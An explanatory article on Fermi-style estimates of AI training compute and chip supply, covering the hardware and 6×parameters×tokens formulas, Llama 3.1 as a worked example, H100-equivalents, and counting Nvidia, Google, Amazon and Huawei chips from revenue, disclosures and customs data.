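# Back-of-envelope estimates of AI compute and GPU supply: how they bound AI scaling, and how far to trust them

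## What a back-of-envelope compute estimate is

A back-of-envelope compute estimate is a rough calculation of how much arithmetic a supply of computer chips can perform, and hence of how large an AI model someone could train with it. A standard example uses the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, cited projections that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The upper figure gives:

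2 million chips × 1e15 operations per second × 40% × 90 days ≈ 6e27 operations

The notation 6e27 means a 6 followed by 27 zeros. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The operations are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures a chip's speed.

An H100's peak speed is about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. No chip sustains its peak for weeks, because chips wait for data from memory and from other chips, and machines break down. The 40% is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful model arithmetic. The 90 days is the length of the training run, the continuous computation that produces one model.

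So if every H100 from 2024 had been used to train a single model for 90 days, the training run would have used about 6e27 FLOP. That is about 300 times the 2e25 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. As of mid-2026, the largest training run in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, or a twelfth of the bound.

The bound depends on its assumptions, and different assumptions can give the same number. Epoch AI also arrived at 6e27 for the chips of 2024, but it assumed that one developer had only a quarter of them, ran them for six months, and used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. The doubled speed and doubled running time offset the smaller share of chips. Running all 2 million chips for six months at 8 bits would give 2.5e28. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that a single cluster of 100,000 H100s running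 for 100 days at 8 bits yields about 6e26 FLOP, close to the figure for Grok 4.

### Fermi estimation

Physicists call this method Fermi estimation, after Enrico Fermi. You break an unknown quantity into factors, guess each factor from something you do know, and multiply them. At the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and used the distance they travelled to estimate the bomb's strength to within a factor of three.

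Few people have an intuition about how many operations a year's chips can support, but there is evidence on each of the factors. Analysts publish shipment estimates, Nvidia publishes chip speeds, and a few developers have described how long their training runs took. A Fermi estimate succeeds if it is within an order of magnitude, a factor of ten, of the truth. It often is, partly because an overestimate of one factor can offset an underestimate of another, though the errors aren't guaranteed to cancel.

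AI forecasters accept such rough answers because companies disclose so little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of how open AI developers are, reported that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects companies were most opaque about. Chip designers also don't disclose exact sales for most chips and most periods, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

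When compute grows fast, even a large error in an estimate moves the predicted date of a given scale by relatively little. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute behind frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, an estimate that is off by a factor of two moves the date by about five months, and one that is off by a factor of ten moves it by about 17 months. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a tenfold error there moves the date by two and a half years. Errors of this size are tolerable for someone judging whether a certain scale is likelier in 2028 or in 2040, but not for someone signing a power contract for next spring. The same error moves the date further when growth is slower. At 1.5-fold a year, a tenfold error would move it by almost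 six years.

### AI chips, training and inference

AI chips are processors that perform many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known; others include Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. This concentration is a large part of why outsiders can estimate the supply, since a few facts about TSMC and its suppliers cover most of the world's production.

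A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, chips repeatedly run text through the model, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the work of training, but a popular model produces answers around the clock for as long as it stays in service. The same chips can usually do either job, so those serving users are unavailable for training the next model. The opening calculation left out inference, which is one reason real training runs fall so far below it.

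Forecasters care about the size of a training run because bigger runs have tended to give better models. GPT-2, from 2019, took around 2e21 FLOP and produced passable paragraphs. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much and could work through sophisticated problems. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, 2026) compares the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. At the frontier, higher training compute explained 80–90% of the differences in performance.

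Among smaller models, however, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. FLOP is therefore a fair proxy for capability at the frontier but a poor one for smaller models. The data also stop in early 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were still new. Epoch AI acknowledges that the relative importance of training compute is less clear once you count the refinements developers make after the main training run.

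### Three meanings of "limit"

People often mean different things by a limit on AI scaling. One meaning is the most that physics allows. During training, the chips process a batch of text, pool their corrections and update the model before starting the next batch. Epoch AI imagined data centres across the United States sharing one run over an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and each update takes two trips, so a 300-day run can fit at most 240 million updates. With batches of 60 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), that caps the run at about 6e31 FLOP, ten thousand times the opening figure.

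Larger batches or a shorter loop would raise this cap, but faster chips would not. Even a limit that starts from the speed of light therefore depends partly on engineering choices.

A second meaning is what planned supply allows, and the 2 million H100s are an example. That number depended on the production lines that TSMC and the memory makers had built, and on decisions about which customers would get the output. When Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would be feasible by 2030, it also considered a case in which TSMC gave all of its advanced capacity to AI chips, which raised the chip limit about tenfold. A supply limit lasts as long as it takes to change the plans behind it, which is about two years for a gigawatt-scale data centre and closer to ten for a new transmission line.

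Compute also depends on what firms will choose to pay for. You et al. cite a statement by Nvidia's chief executive that implies an average price of about $25,000 for the H100 and its close relatives, so the chips in the opening example would have cost some $50 billion. The buyer would still own them after 90 days, but that is about as much as Google's entire capital expenditure in 2024, which was $52 billion.

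Spending on compute can grow faster than factories can expand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. But budgets are limited too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. A June 2026 analysis by Isabel Juniewicz, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow within months. Beyond that point the companies have to borrow, draw down savings or raise money from investors, and the limit on their spending depends on what lenders and shareholders believe about AI's future profits.

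The opening calculation estimates only supply. It can show that the H100s of 2024 could not have supported a training run of 1e29 FLOP, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone would attempt one of 6e27 FLOP.

### Trend lines and industry models

There are two other common ways to forecast compute, and a back-of-envelope estimate sits somewhere between them.

The simpler one is to extend a trend. If the largest run has grown fivefold a year, one multiplies by five for each year ahead. This requires no knowledge of chips, and it has worked well for long stretches. Its weakness is that it ignores whether enough chips will exist. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while the computing power of new chips grows 2.5-fold, as in the growth rates above, the run doubles every year relative to the chip supply.

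Longer runs can make up part of the difference, because a chip that works for twice as long does twice the work. Epoch AI found that training times at the frontier have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. If that growth continues, developers will reach that length around 2027. After that, either the largest run must use a growing share of the world's chips or growth in training compute must slow. Seeing this constraint requires an estimate of chip supply as well as the trend line.

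Detailed industry modelling lies at the other end. You and colleagues reconstruct Nvidia's sales quarter by quarter. They start with Nvidia's reported revenue, split it among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, and divide each part by a range of plausible prices. Then they run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the number of chips, to show how widely the answers spread. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, one entry for early 2022 has a median of about 148,000 chips, with 90% of the simulated answers between 113,000 and 191,000.

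That range is far narrower than a factor of ten, but producing it took a lot of work. The method still multiplies and divides uncertain factors, and some of the inputs are still guesses, such as the prices that large customers negotiate in private. In practice, forecasters mix the approaches. They multiply a chip count from a detailed model by a rounded utilisation and a rounded run length, then compare the result with a trend. Even if the chip count is careful, the result can't be more exact than its roughest factor.

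### From chips to a ceiling

A full estimate of how far AI can scale combines several of these calculations in sequence. Forecasters first convert between chips and FLOP to find how many chips a run of a given size needs. Next, they count the existing stock of AI chips. Because a newer chip may do the work of several H100s, they express the stock in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same peak FLOP/s. They then add future production, which depends on silicon wafers, packaging, memory and the machines that print the circuits.

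You can estimate how many chips a company uses from either its power capacity or its spending, because every chip needs electricity and a buyer. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into about 1.7 million H100 equivalents. As a rough check, Epoch AI also estimated the number from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and plausible rental prices, and got a broadly similar result.

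The forecaster then subtracts what rival companies and inference would use from the world total, which leaves the share that one developer could devote to a single run. The forecaster now has a ceiling for each input on the same date, such as the largest run that the chips would allow and the largest that the power would allow. The input with the lowest ceiling is the binding constraint, and its ceiling is the largest run that anyone could carry out.

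## From GPUs to FLOP: the size of a training run

There are two ways to calculate how much compute a training run used. One starts from the hardware, like the opening calculation:

compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The other starts from the model and doesn't need any information about chips:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and a token counts again each time it is used in training. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) describes both approaches. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says the institute prefers the model formula because the hardware formula usually requires a guess about utilisation.

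Unlike most developers, Meta published enough details to apply both formulas when it released Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in July 2024.

### Where the 6 comes from

In a forward pass, a language model processes a token and predicts the next one. Nearly all the computation consists of multiplying each parameter by an incoming number and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter.

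Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes two calculations for each layer. One finds how the error would change if the layer's parameters changed slightly, which determines their adjustment. The other finds how the error would change if the layer's inputs changed. Those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the previous layer's adjustment depends on this result. Each calculation takes as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter.

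*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same result with matrices. If a layer has P × M parameters and processes N tokens, the forward pass takes 2NPM operations and the backward pass takes 4NPM. Training therefore takes 6NPM, or six operations per parameter per token.

The rule leaves out one kind of work. In a step called attention, the model compares each token with other tokens in the same text, and the cost of these comparisons depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the full cost of the forward pass:

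operations per token = 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × text length × attention width

The second term was small for the models in that study, so the factor of 6 leaves it out. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so the second term adds about 4% with texts of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the training. An NVIDIA benchmarking guide gives a count for the same model that is about 9% above the rule. But Meta also used texts of 131,072 tokens in a later stage, and at that length the second term would add about two-thirds. The rule gives too low a count for any model trained mainly on very long texts.

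### Llama 3.1 both ways

The model formula gives:

6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8e25 FLOP

Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported the same figure. For the hardware formula, Epoch AI gives 16,000 H100s and 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 9.89e14 FLOP/s, and the Llama Team measured a utilisation of 38–43%. Taking 40%:

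16,000 chips × 9.89e14 FLOP/s × 40% × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 3.9e25 FLOP

The results are within 4% of each other, but this is a weaker test than it seems. Engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the number of operations the model requires by the number the chips could have done at peak speed, so putting that utilisation into the hardware formula gives back the operation count you started with. The agreement mostly confirms that the chip count and the 72 days are about right.

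The 30.84 million GPU-hours of training that Meta (2024) reported in the model's documentation fit less well. They equal 78 days on 16,384 H100s, which implies an overall utilisation of only 35%. Part of the gap is probably time when the cluster wasn't training. The Llama Team listed 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from faults in the GPUs' memory.

Utilisation also fell as Meta added chips, from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384. Meta kept the amount of text per update constant, so doubling the chips halved the work each group of GPUs did before exchanging data with the others. Utilisation was 38% in the stage with very long texts.

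Outsiders usually have to assume a utilisation rate. Sevilla and colleagues recommended 30% for language models, and Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. With that range, someone who knew only the chips and duration of the Llama run would have estimated between 3e25 and 5e25 FLOP. This is a narrow range for a Fermi estimate, and utilisation is one of the safer factors in the formula.

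### How many H100s does a run of 2e29 FLOP need?

You can also run the hardware formula backwards:

number of chips = compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

Epoch AI considered a training run of 2e29 FLOP feasible by 2030. With the settings of the Llama run (16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and 72 days), it would need about 81 million H100s.

Epoch AI put the requirement at "almost 20M" because it assumed 8-bit numbers, which halve the number of chips needed, and a six-month run, which divides it by another 2.5. At 40% utilisation, this comes to 16 million H100s. Using exactly 20 million with the same settings would imply 32% utilisation.

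The length of the run matters more than utilisation here. Raising utilisation from 30% to 50% cuts the number of chips needed from 21 million to 13 million. Lengthening the run from two months to nine, the range Epoch AI considered, cuts it from 48 million to 11 million. A claim that a model "needs" a certain number of GPUs therefore means little without a duration.

### Which peak speed to use

The same chip has several peak speeds, so even though the figure comes from a datasheet, choosing the wrong one can double the compute estimate.

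One reason is the number format. Chips calculate faster when they use fewer bits per number, but each number is less precise. An H100's peak doubles to 1.979e15 FLOP/s at 8 bits, and newer chips also support 4-bit arithmetic, which typically doubles the speed again.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. In 2024, Epoch AI expected developers to switch to 8 bits by 2030, and noted that the startup Inflection had already done so with Inflection-2. It conservatively assumed that 4-bit training wouldn't prove useful. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* now describes 8-bit formats as widely used for training at the major labs. At 16 bits, the 2e29 FLOP run would take 32 million H100s instead of 16 million.

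The number format doesn't affect the model formula, since the model needs the same number of operations at any precision. Epoch AI's database also counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. One run can therefore use twice as much hardware as another with the same FLOP.

Sparsity is another source of error. NVIDIA's H100 datasheet (2024) lists a 16-bit speed of about 2e15 FLOP/s, with a footnote giving half that figure without sparsity. The higher speed applies only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern, so the chip can skip them. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *NVIDIA GTC 2025* that nobody uses this feature and that the dense speed, without skipping, is what matters in practice.

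The mistake is easy to make because 1.979e15 FLOP/s is both the H100's sparse 16-bit speed and its dense 8-bit speed. Using that number for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained at 16 bits, would give 7.8e25 FLOP, twice the true figure.

"GPU" can also mean either a die or a package. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a package is the finished component, which contains one or more dies and their memory. An H100 package has one processor die, while a package from Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, has two. In 2025 Nvidia announced that "Blackwell was named wrong" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027*). Patel and colleagues explain that Nvidia planned to count each die as a GPU starting with the following generation, Rubin. A rack with 72 Rubin packages was therefore named NVL144, after its 144 processor dies.

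The differences between these conventions multiply, so two correct speeds for "a Blackwell GPU" can differ by a factor of 16. One die does about 1.25e15 FLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, and a package does about 2e16 FLOP/s in sparse 4-bit arithmetic.

### H100-equivalents

The H100-equivalent (H100e) avoids most of this confusion by setting a single convention. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit peak speed by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1.979e15 FLOP/s.

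A Blackwell package has a dense 8-bit peak of about 5e15 FLOP/s, so it equals 5 ÷ 1.979 ≈ 2.5 H100e. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them would be 2.3 million H100e.

The table gives approximate dense speeds per package. The Blackwell and Rubin figures follow from the speeds per die in Nesov (2026), *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

| Package | 16-bit FLOP/s | 8-bit FLOP/s | 4-bit FLOP/s | H100e |
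|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (one die) | 1e15 | 2e15 | none listed | 1 |
| Blackwell (two dies) | 2.5e15 | 5e15 | 1e16 | 2.5 |
| Rubin (two dies) | 4e15 | 1.75e16 | 3.5e16 | 8.8 |

On these figures, 6.4 million Blackwell packages or 1.8 million Rubin packages could replace 16 million H100s. Nesov puts OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, at 800,000 Blackwell dies, which is 400,000 packages, or about 1 million H100e. Mistaking the dies for packages would double the estimate to 2 million H100e.

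Epoch AI argues that the choice of 8 bits rarely matters, because a chip's speed usually halves when the number of bits doubles. Rubin is an exception because its 8-bit speed is 4.4 times its 16-bit speed. A Rubin package matches almost nine H100s at 8 bits but only four at 16 bits. Once Rubin makes up a large part of the world's stock, a total in H100e will overstate how much 16-bit training the chips can do.

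The H100e also reflects only chips' rated speeds. It leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter especially for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a separate index to compare chips for inference.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The model formula works well for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all of its parameters for every token. Many newer models have a mixture-of-experts design, with many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters. Only these count in the formula, because the others aren't used in the arithmetic for that token.

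Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion total parameters. It has 384 experts, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*. Only about one parameter in 30 is active, a ratio mentioned in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, so the training run took around 3e24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Using the total parameter count in the formula would instead give 9e25 FLOP, more than twice Llama's compute.

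The same discussion assumes that leading American models activate about one parameter in eight, but their developers don't disclose the ratio. If a leak gives a model's total parameter count, the estimate of its active parameters is almost four times as high at one in eight as at one in 30.

### Reinforcement learning

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, such as math questions, and a program or another model grades its answers. Training then makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. This is a large part of how developers make reasoning models.

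Both formulas can go wrong here. Generating an answer requires only forward passes, which take two operations per parameter per token, but the model may generate far more text than it learns from. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Learning takes 6 × 100 billion × 1 trillion = 6e23 FLOP, and generation takes 2 × 100 billion × 10 trillion = 2e24 FLOP. Applying the model formula to the training tokens alone would miss more than three-quarters of the total compute.

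The hardware formula tends to overestimate the compute used in a run with a lot of reinforcement learning, while the model formula is likely to underestimate it. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. Utilisation can then fall far below 40%, so assuming 40% for the whole period makes the estimate too high.

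### Estimates for undisclosed models

Outsiders don't know the parameter count or the number of training tokens for most leading models of 2026, so they usually start from the hardware. They infer the number of chips from what a company's data centres could hold.

Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3e27 FLOP to pretrain, meaning the main stage of training, before reinforcement learning. He thinks that this is probably the scale of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He reasons that each leading company had 1–2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and could give about 300 megawatts of it to one pretraining run. That would power 200,000 H100s. He then assumes 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and three months:

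200,000 chips × 2e15 FLOP/s × 40% × 3 months ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP

This is 2.6 times the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest in Epoch AI's data. It is a reasonable central guess, but every factor in it is an assumption. Even if the figure of 200,000 chips is right, the total could be 3e26 FLOP for a two-month run at 16 bits and 30% utilisation, or 3e27 for a six-month run at 8 bits and 50% utilisation.

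Nesov also describes a model that would fit this budget, with 1.3 trillion active parameters and 160 trillion training tokens. He derived these numbers from the estimate, so the fact that they satisfy the model formula doesn't corroborate it. One guess in the discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* is that Anthropic's Mythos has 800 billion active parameters. With the same number of tokens, that would mean about 8e26 FLOP.

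When even the hardware is unclear, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It combines the results from many benchmarks with what it knows about the developer's chips. This method is less reliable because a more efficient developer gets the same score with less compute, so Epoch AI sometimes restricts the comparison to models of similar efficiency. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

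Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three confidence labels, and each label stands for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of three. An estimate can qualify even if the utilisation is a guess, as long as the developer disclosed the other inputs. "Likely" means within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported one GPU running for a week but not the number format, which alone could change the estimate fourfold. "Speculative" means within a factor of 31, and usually applies when the chips and the training time are guesses.

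GPT-4 is in the "speculative" group. Epoch AI's estimate of 2e25 FLOP relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and duration. Nesov gets 2.1e25 from rumours of 20,000–25,000 A100s, but the two estimates may well rely on the same leaks. The label's margin of a factor of 31 either way would allow anything from 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP. The top of that range is above Grok 4's compute, and Grok 4 came out two years later, so the label probably overstates the uncertainty in GPT-4's compute. One reason may be that Epoch AI gives each model a single label, based on whichever of its compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain.

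## Counting the AI chips that exist

Nobody publishes a count of the world's AI chips, but Nvidia, which sells most of them, reports its revenue every quarter. Dividing that revenue by an average price gives a rough count:

number of chips = revenue from AI chips ÷ average price per chip

An early version of this calculation needed only a few figures. Over the ten quarters to July 2024, Nvidia's data-centre division took in $111 billion. The division also sells networking equipment, the cables and switches that link chips into clusters. Epoch AI estimated that AI chips brought in 80–85% of the total, or about $90 billion. It then assumed that every chip Nvidia sold in 2022 was an A100, at $10,000–15,000, and that every later one was an H100, at $20,000–40,000. With prices near the middle of those ranges, the calculation is:

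2022: $11.5 billion ÷ $12,000 ≈ 960,000 A100s ≈ 0.3 million H100e

2023 to mid-2024: $80 billion ÷ $28,000 ≈ 2.9 million H100s

The sum is close to Epoch AI's published figure of roughly 3 million H100e. The revenue figure is reliable, so most of the uncertainty comes from the price. At $40,000 per H100, the second line falls to 2 million chips, and at $20,000 it rises to 4 million.

### Splitting the revenue by chip

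The detailed model by You and colleagues replaces the assumption of one chip per year with a split between chips for each quarter. Nvidia reports its "compute" revenue separately from networking, so there is no longer any need to guess that share. Compute revenue was $102 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025 and $111 billion in the nine months after that. The model removes the few per cent of this revenue that comes from software and cloud services.

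Nvidia told investors that its Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 (about a third of the total) and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. By the autumn, it said, the B300, an upgraded Blackwell with more memory, made up two-thirds of Blackwell sales.

The prices come from press reports and analysts. The table shows the price ranges in Epoch AI's model and how much computing power a million dollars buys at the middle of each range.

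| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.32 | 26 |
| H20 | $10,000–15,000 | 0.15 | 12 |
| H100 and H200 | $22,000–35,000 | 1 | 36 |
| B200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | 68 |
| B300 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.5 | 59 |

The H20 is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI's sales data include about 960,000 of them for 2024, close to the 1 million that analysts estimated at the time. Those chips cost about $12 billion but amount to only 144,000 H100e. The same money would have bought about 430,000 H100s at $28,000 each.

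Even so, the split made little difference to the total for mid-2024. Adding up Nvidia's chips in the detailed data gives about 2.9 million H100e by the end of July 2024, against 3 million from the crude version. Both use the same revenue, so their agreement can't confirm the prices, but it does show that the shortcut caused little error while H100s made up most of Nvidia's sales. By late 2025 they no longer did, and treating Blackwell revenue as H100 revenue would have missed at least 40% of the computing power.

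Nvidia sells some of its chips already built into servers, so part of its compute revenue comes from other components. In one cost breakdown, an eight-GPU H100 server cost 38% more than the eight GPUs alone. Server sales raise the average price by much less than that, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to account for this effect.

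### Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many GPUs of the Hopper (H100 and H200) and Blackwell generations the company had sold through October, excluding China. These figures are the best test of the revenue method so far.

| Sales through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Huang's disclosure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
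| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in H100e | 10.7 million | 11.5 million | −7% |

These errors are small for a method that takes its prices from press reports. The combined error is smaller than the Blackwell error because the model overcounts Hoppers and undercounts Blackwells.

The Hopper figure isn't an independent test, though, because Epoch AI raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. He had said that the 4 million Hoppers brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion to Hopper. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, and rounding is unlikely to explain the difference from Huang's 4 million. At $30,000 each, it would be 4.2 million.

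Rounding and server components may each explain part of the $26 billion difference. Sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU that the model leaves out, probably explain little of it, because one analyst forecast that they would total only $2–3 billion in 2023.

Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap. Huang's figure was 6 million, counting dies, and the model's 2.54 million packages contain only 5.1 million. The model may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper, which would explain why its Hopper count is too high and its Blackwell count too low. But the 300,000 extra Hoppers account for only about $8 billion in revenue, enough for about 220,000 Blackwells, or half of the shortfall.

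Blackwell prices may also have been lower than Epoch AI assumed. The same revenue would account for 3 million chips only if the average price were about $33,000 instead of $39,000. The lower price is at the bottom of the assumed range for the B200 and below the range for the B300. Sales of cheaper versions, such as the less powerful B100, could have lowered the average. Epoch AI did not resolve the difference.

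Mistaking the 6 million for complete GPUs would have been a much larger error. It would have put Blackwell alone at 15 million H100e instead of 7.5 million. The extra 7.5 million is almost half of all the AI computing power that chip companies had sold by that autumn.

### Google, Amazon and Huawei

Epoch AI attributes over 60% of the world's AI computing power to Nvidia. The other large designers disclose less about their chips, so the revenue method needs substitutes for the missing figures.

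Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders production from TSMC. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion in AI chip revenue for its 2024 fiscal year and has told investors that custom AI processors make up 65–70% of its revenue from AI chips. Meta, the other main customer for these processors, spent about $1 billion. That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google's TPUs.

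TPUs had no market price in this period because Google was the only buyer. Epoch AI therefore adds up the cost of the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it, the packaging that joins them, and the remaining parts and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The TPUv7 costs roughly $5,000 to make, so a 60% margin implies a price of $12,500. Broadcom doesn't publish its margin on TPUs, and Epoch AI considers anything from 50% to 65% plausible. The price could therefore be from $10,000 to $14,300, a range that changes the estimated number of chips by about 40%. Outside estimates of the TPUv7's price have ranged from $8,000 to $13,000.

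The split between TPU models is also uncertain, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts to estimate it. The v5p costs more than twice as much as the v5e, which Google used in the same period, but it is also more than twice as fast. Confusing the two would therefore make the chip count very wrong but hardly change the total computing power in H100e.

Using Nvidia's prices to estimate Google's compute from its spending would be a worse mistake, because a dollar spent on a TPU v6e in late 2025 bought almost six times as much performance as a dollar spent on an H100, according to Epoch AI.

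Amazon mostly rents out its Trainium chips instead of selling them, so outsiders can't estimate how many exist by dividing sales revenue by price. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. Epoch's estimate was about 1.8 times as large.

Much of the evidence for the estimate came from two Amazon campuses that serve Anthropic, where satellite images and company statements suggested there were about a million chips. Epoch AI then had to guess how many Trainium2 chips were elsewhere. If the total were 2.5 million, the two campuses would have held about 40% of them, but by Amazon's figure they held nearly three-quarters. In its January data, Epoch AI had said it was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million.

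The mistake had little effect on the world total. A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's speed, so the 1.1 million chips that didn't exist came to 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world's stock.

For Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which disagree widely for 2025. SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 units of the 910C, Huawei's main AI chip, and 152,000 of the older 910B. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department put the total at 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips that China could make without foreign parts.

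Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei was 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000–620,000, and mostly followed SemiAnalysis, whose work was more detailed. Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000, so the interval looks too narrow. On either estimate, Huawei made up no more than about 5% of the computing power sold that year.

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in selling chips to outside customers, said that its AI GPUs brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. But it reports revenue from GPUs and server processors together, so Epoch AI has to estimate the GPU share in most quarters. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch estimated that AI GPUs made up 25–40% of AMD's data-centre revenue.

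Epoch AI also tracks chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, but leaves out those from several other designers, including Microsoft, Meta and startups such as Cerebras. It thinks the omitted chips together probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. For most of the chips it tracks, its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate.

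### Customs records

Customs records can provide an independent check because importers have to declare goods at the border even if the chip's designer publishes nothing. In October 2026, Epoch AI released a database that combines these records with data on domestic production. The main result, given in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, is that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

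Trade statistics are easy to misread, however. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes about a tenth, so it should import about 15% of world production. Yet its recorded chip imports were only $40 billion, or 3% of the world's total, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Many chips cross the border inside finished products, and AI chips often arrive inside servers, which have their own customs category.

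UN trade data treat Hong Kong and mainland China separately, so world export totals also count a chip twice if it passes through Hong Kong on its way to the mainland. Any trade-based measure, such as the monthly series of AI-related imports in a Federal Reserve (2026) staff note, depends on which goods it counts.

Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal sales that companies don't report. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

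If the whole gap consisted of Blackwell servers at $45,000 per GPU, it would come to about 70,000 GPUs, or 180,000 H100e. That would add substantially to China's supply but is only about 1% of the world's. It wouldn't change the world total, because Nvidia's revenue already includes chips that buyers later smuggle.

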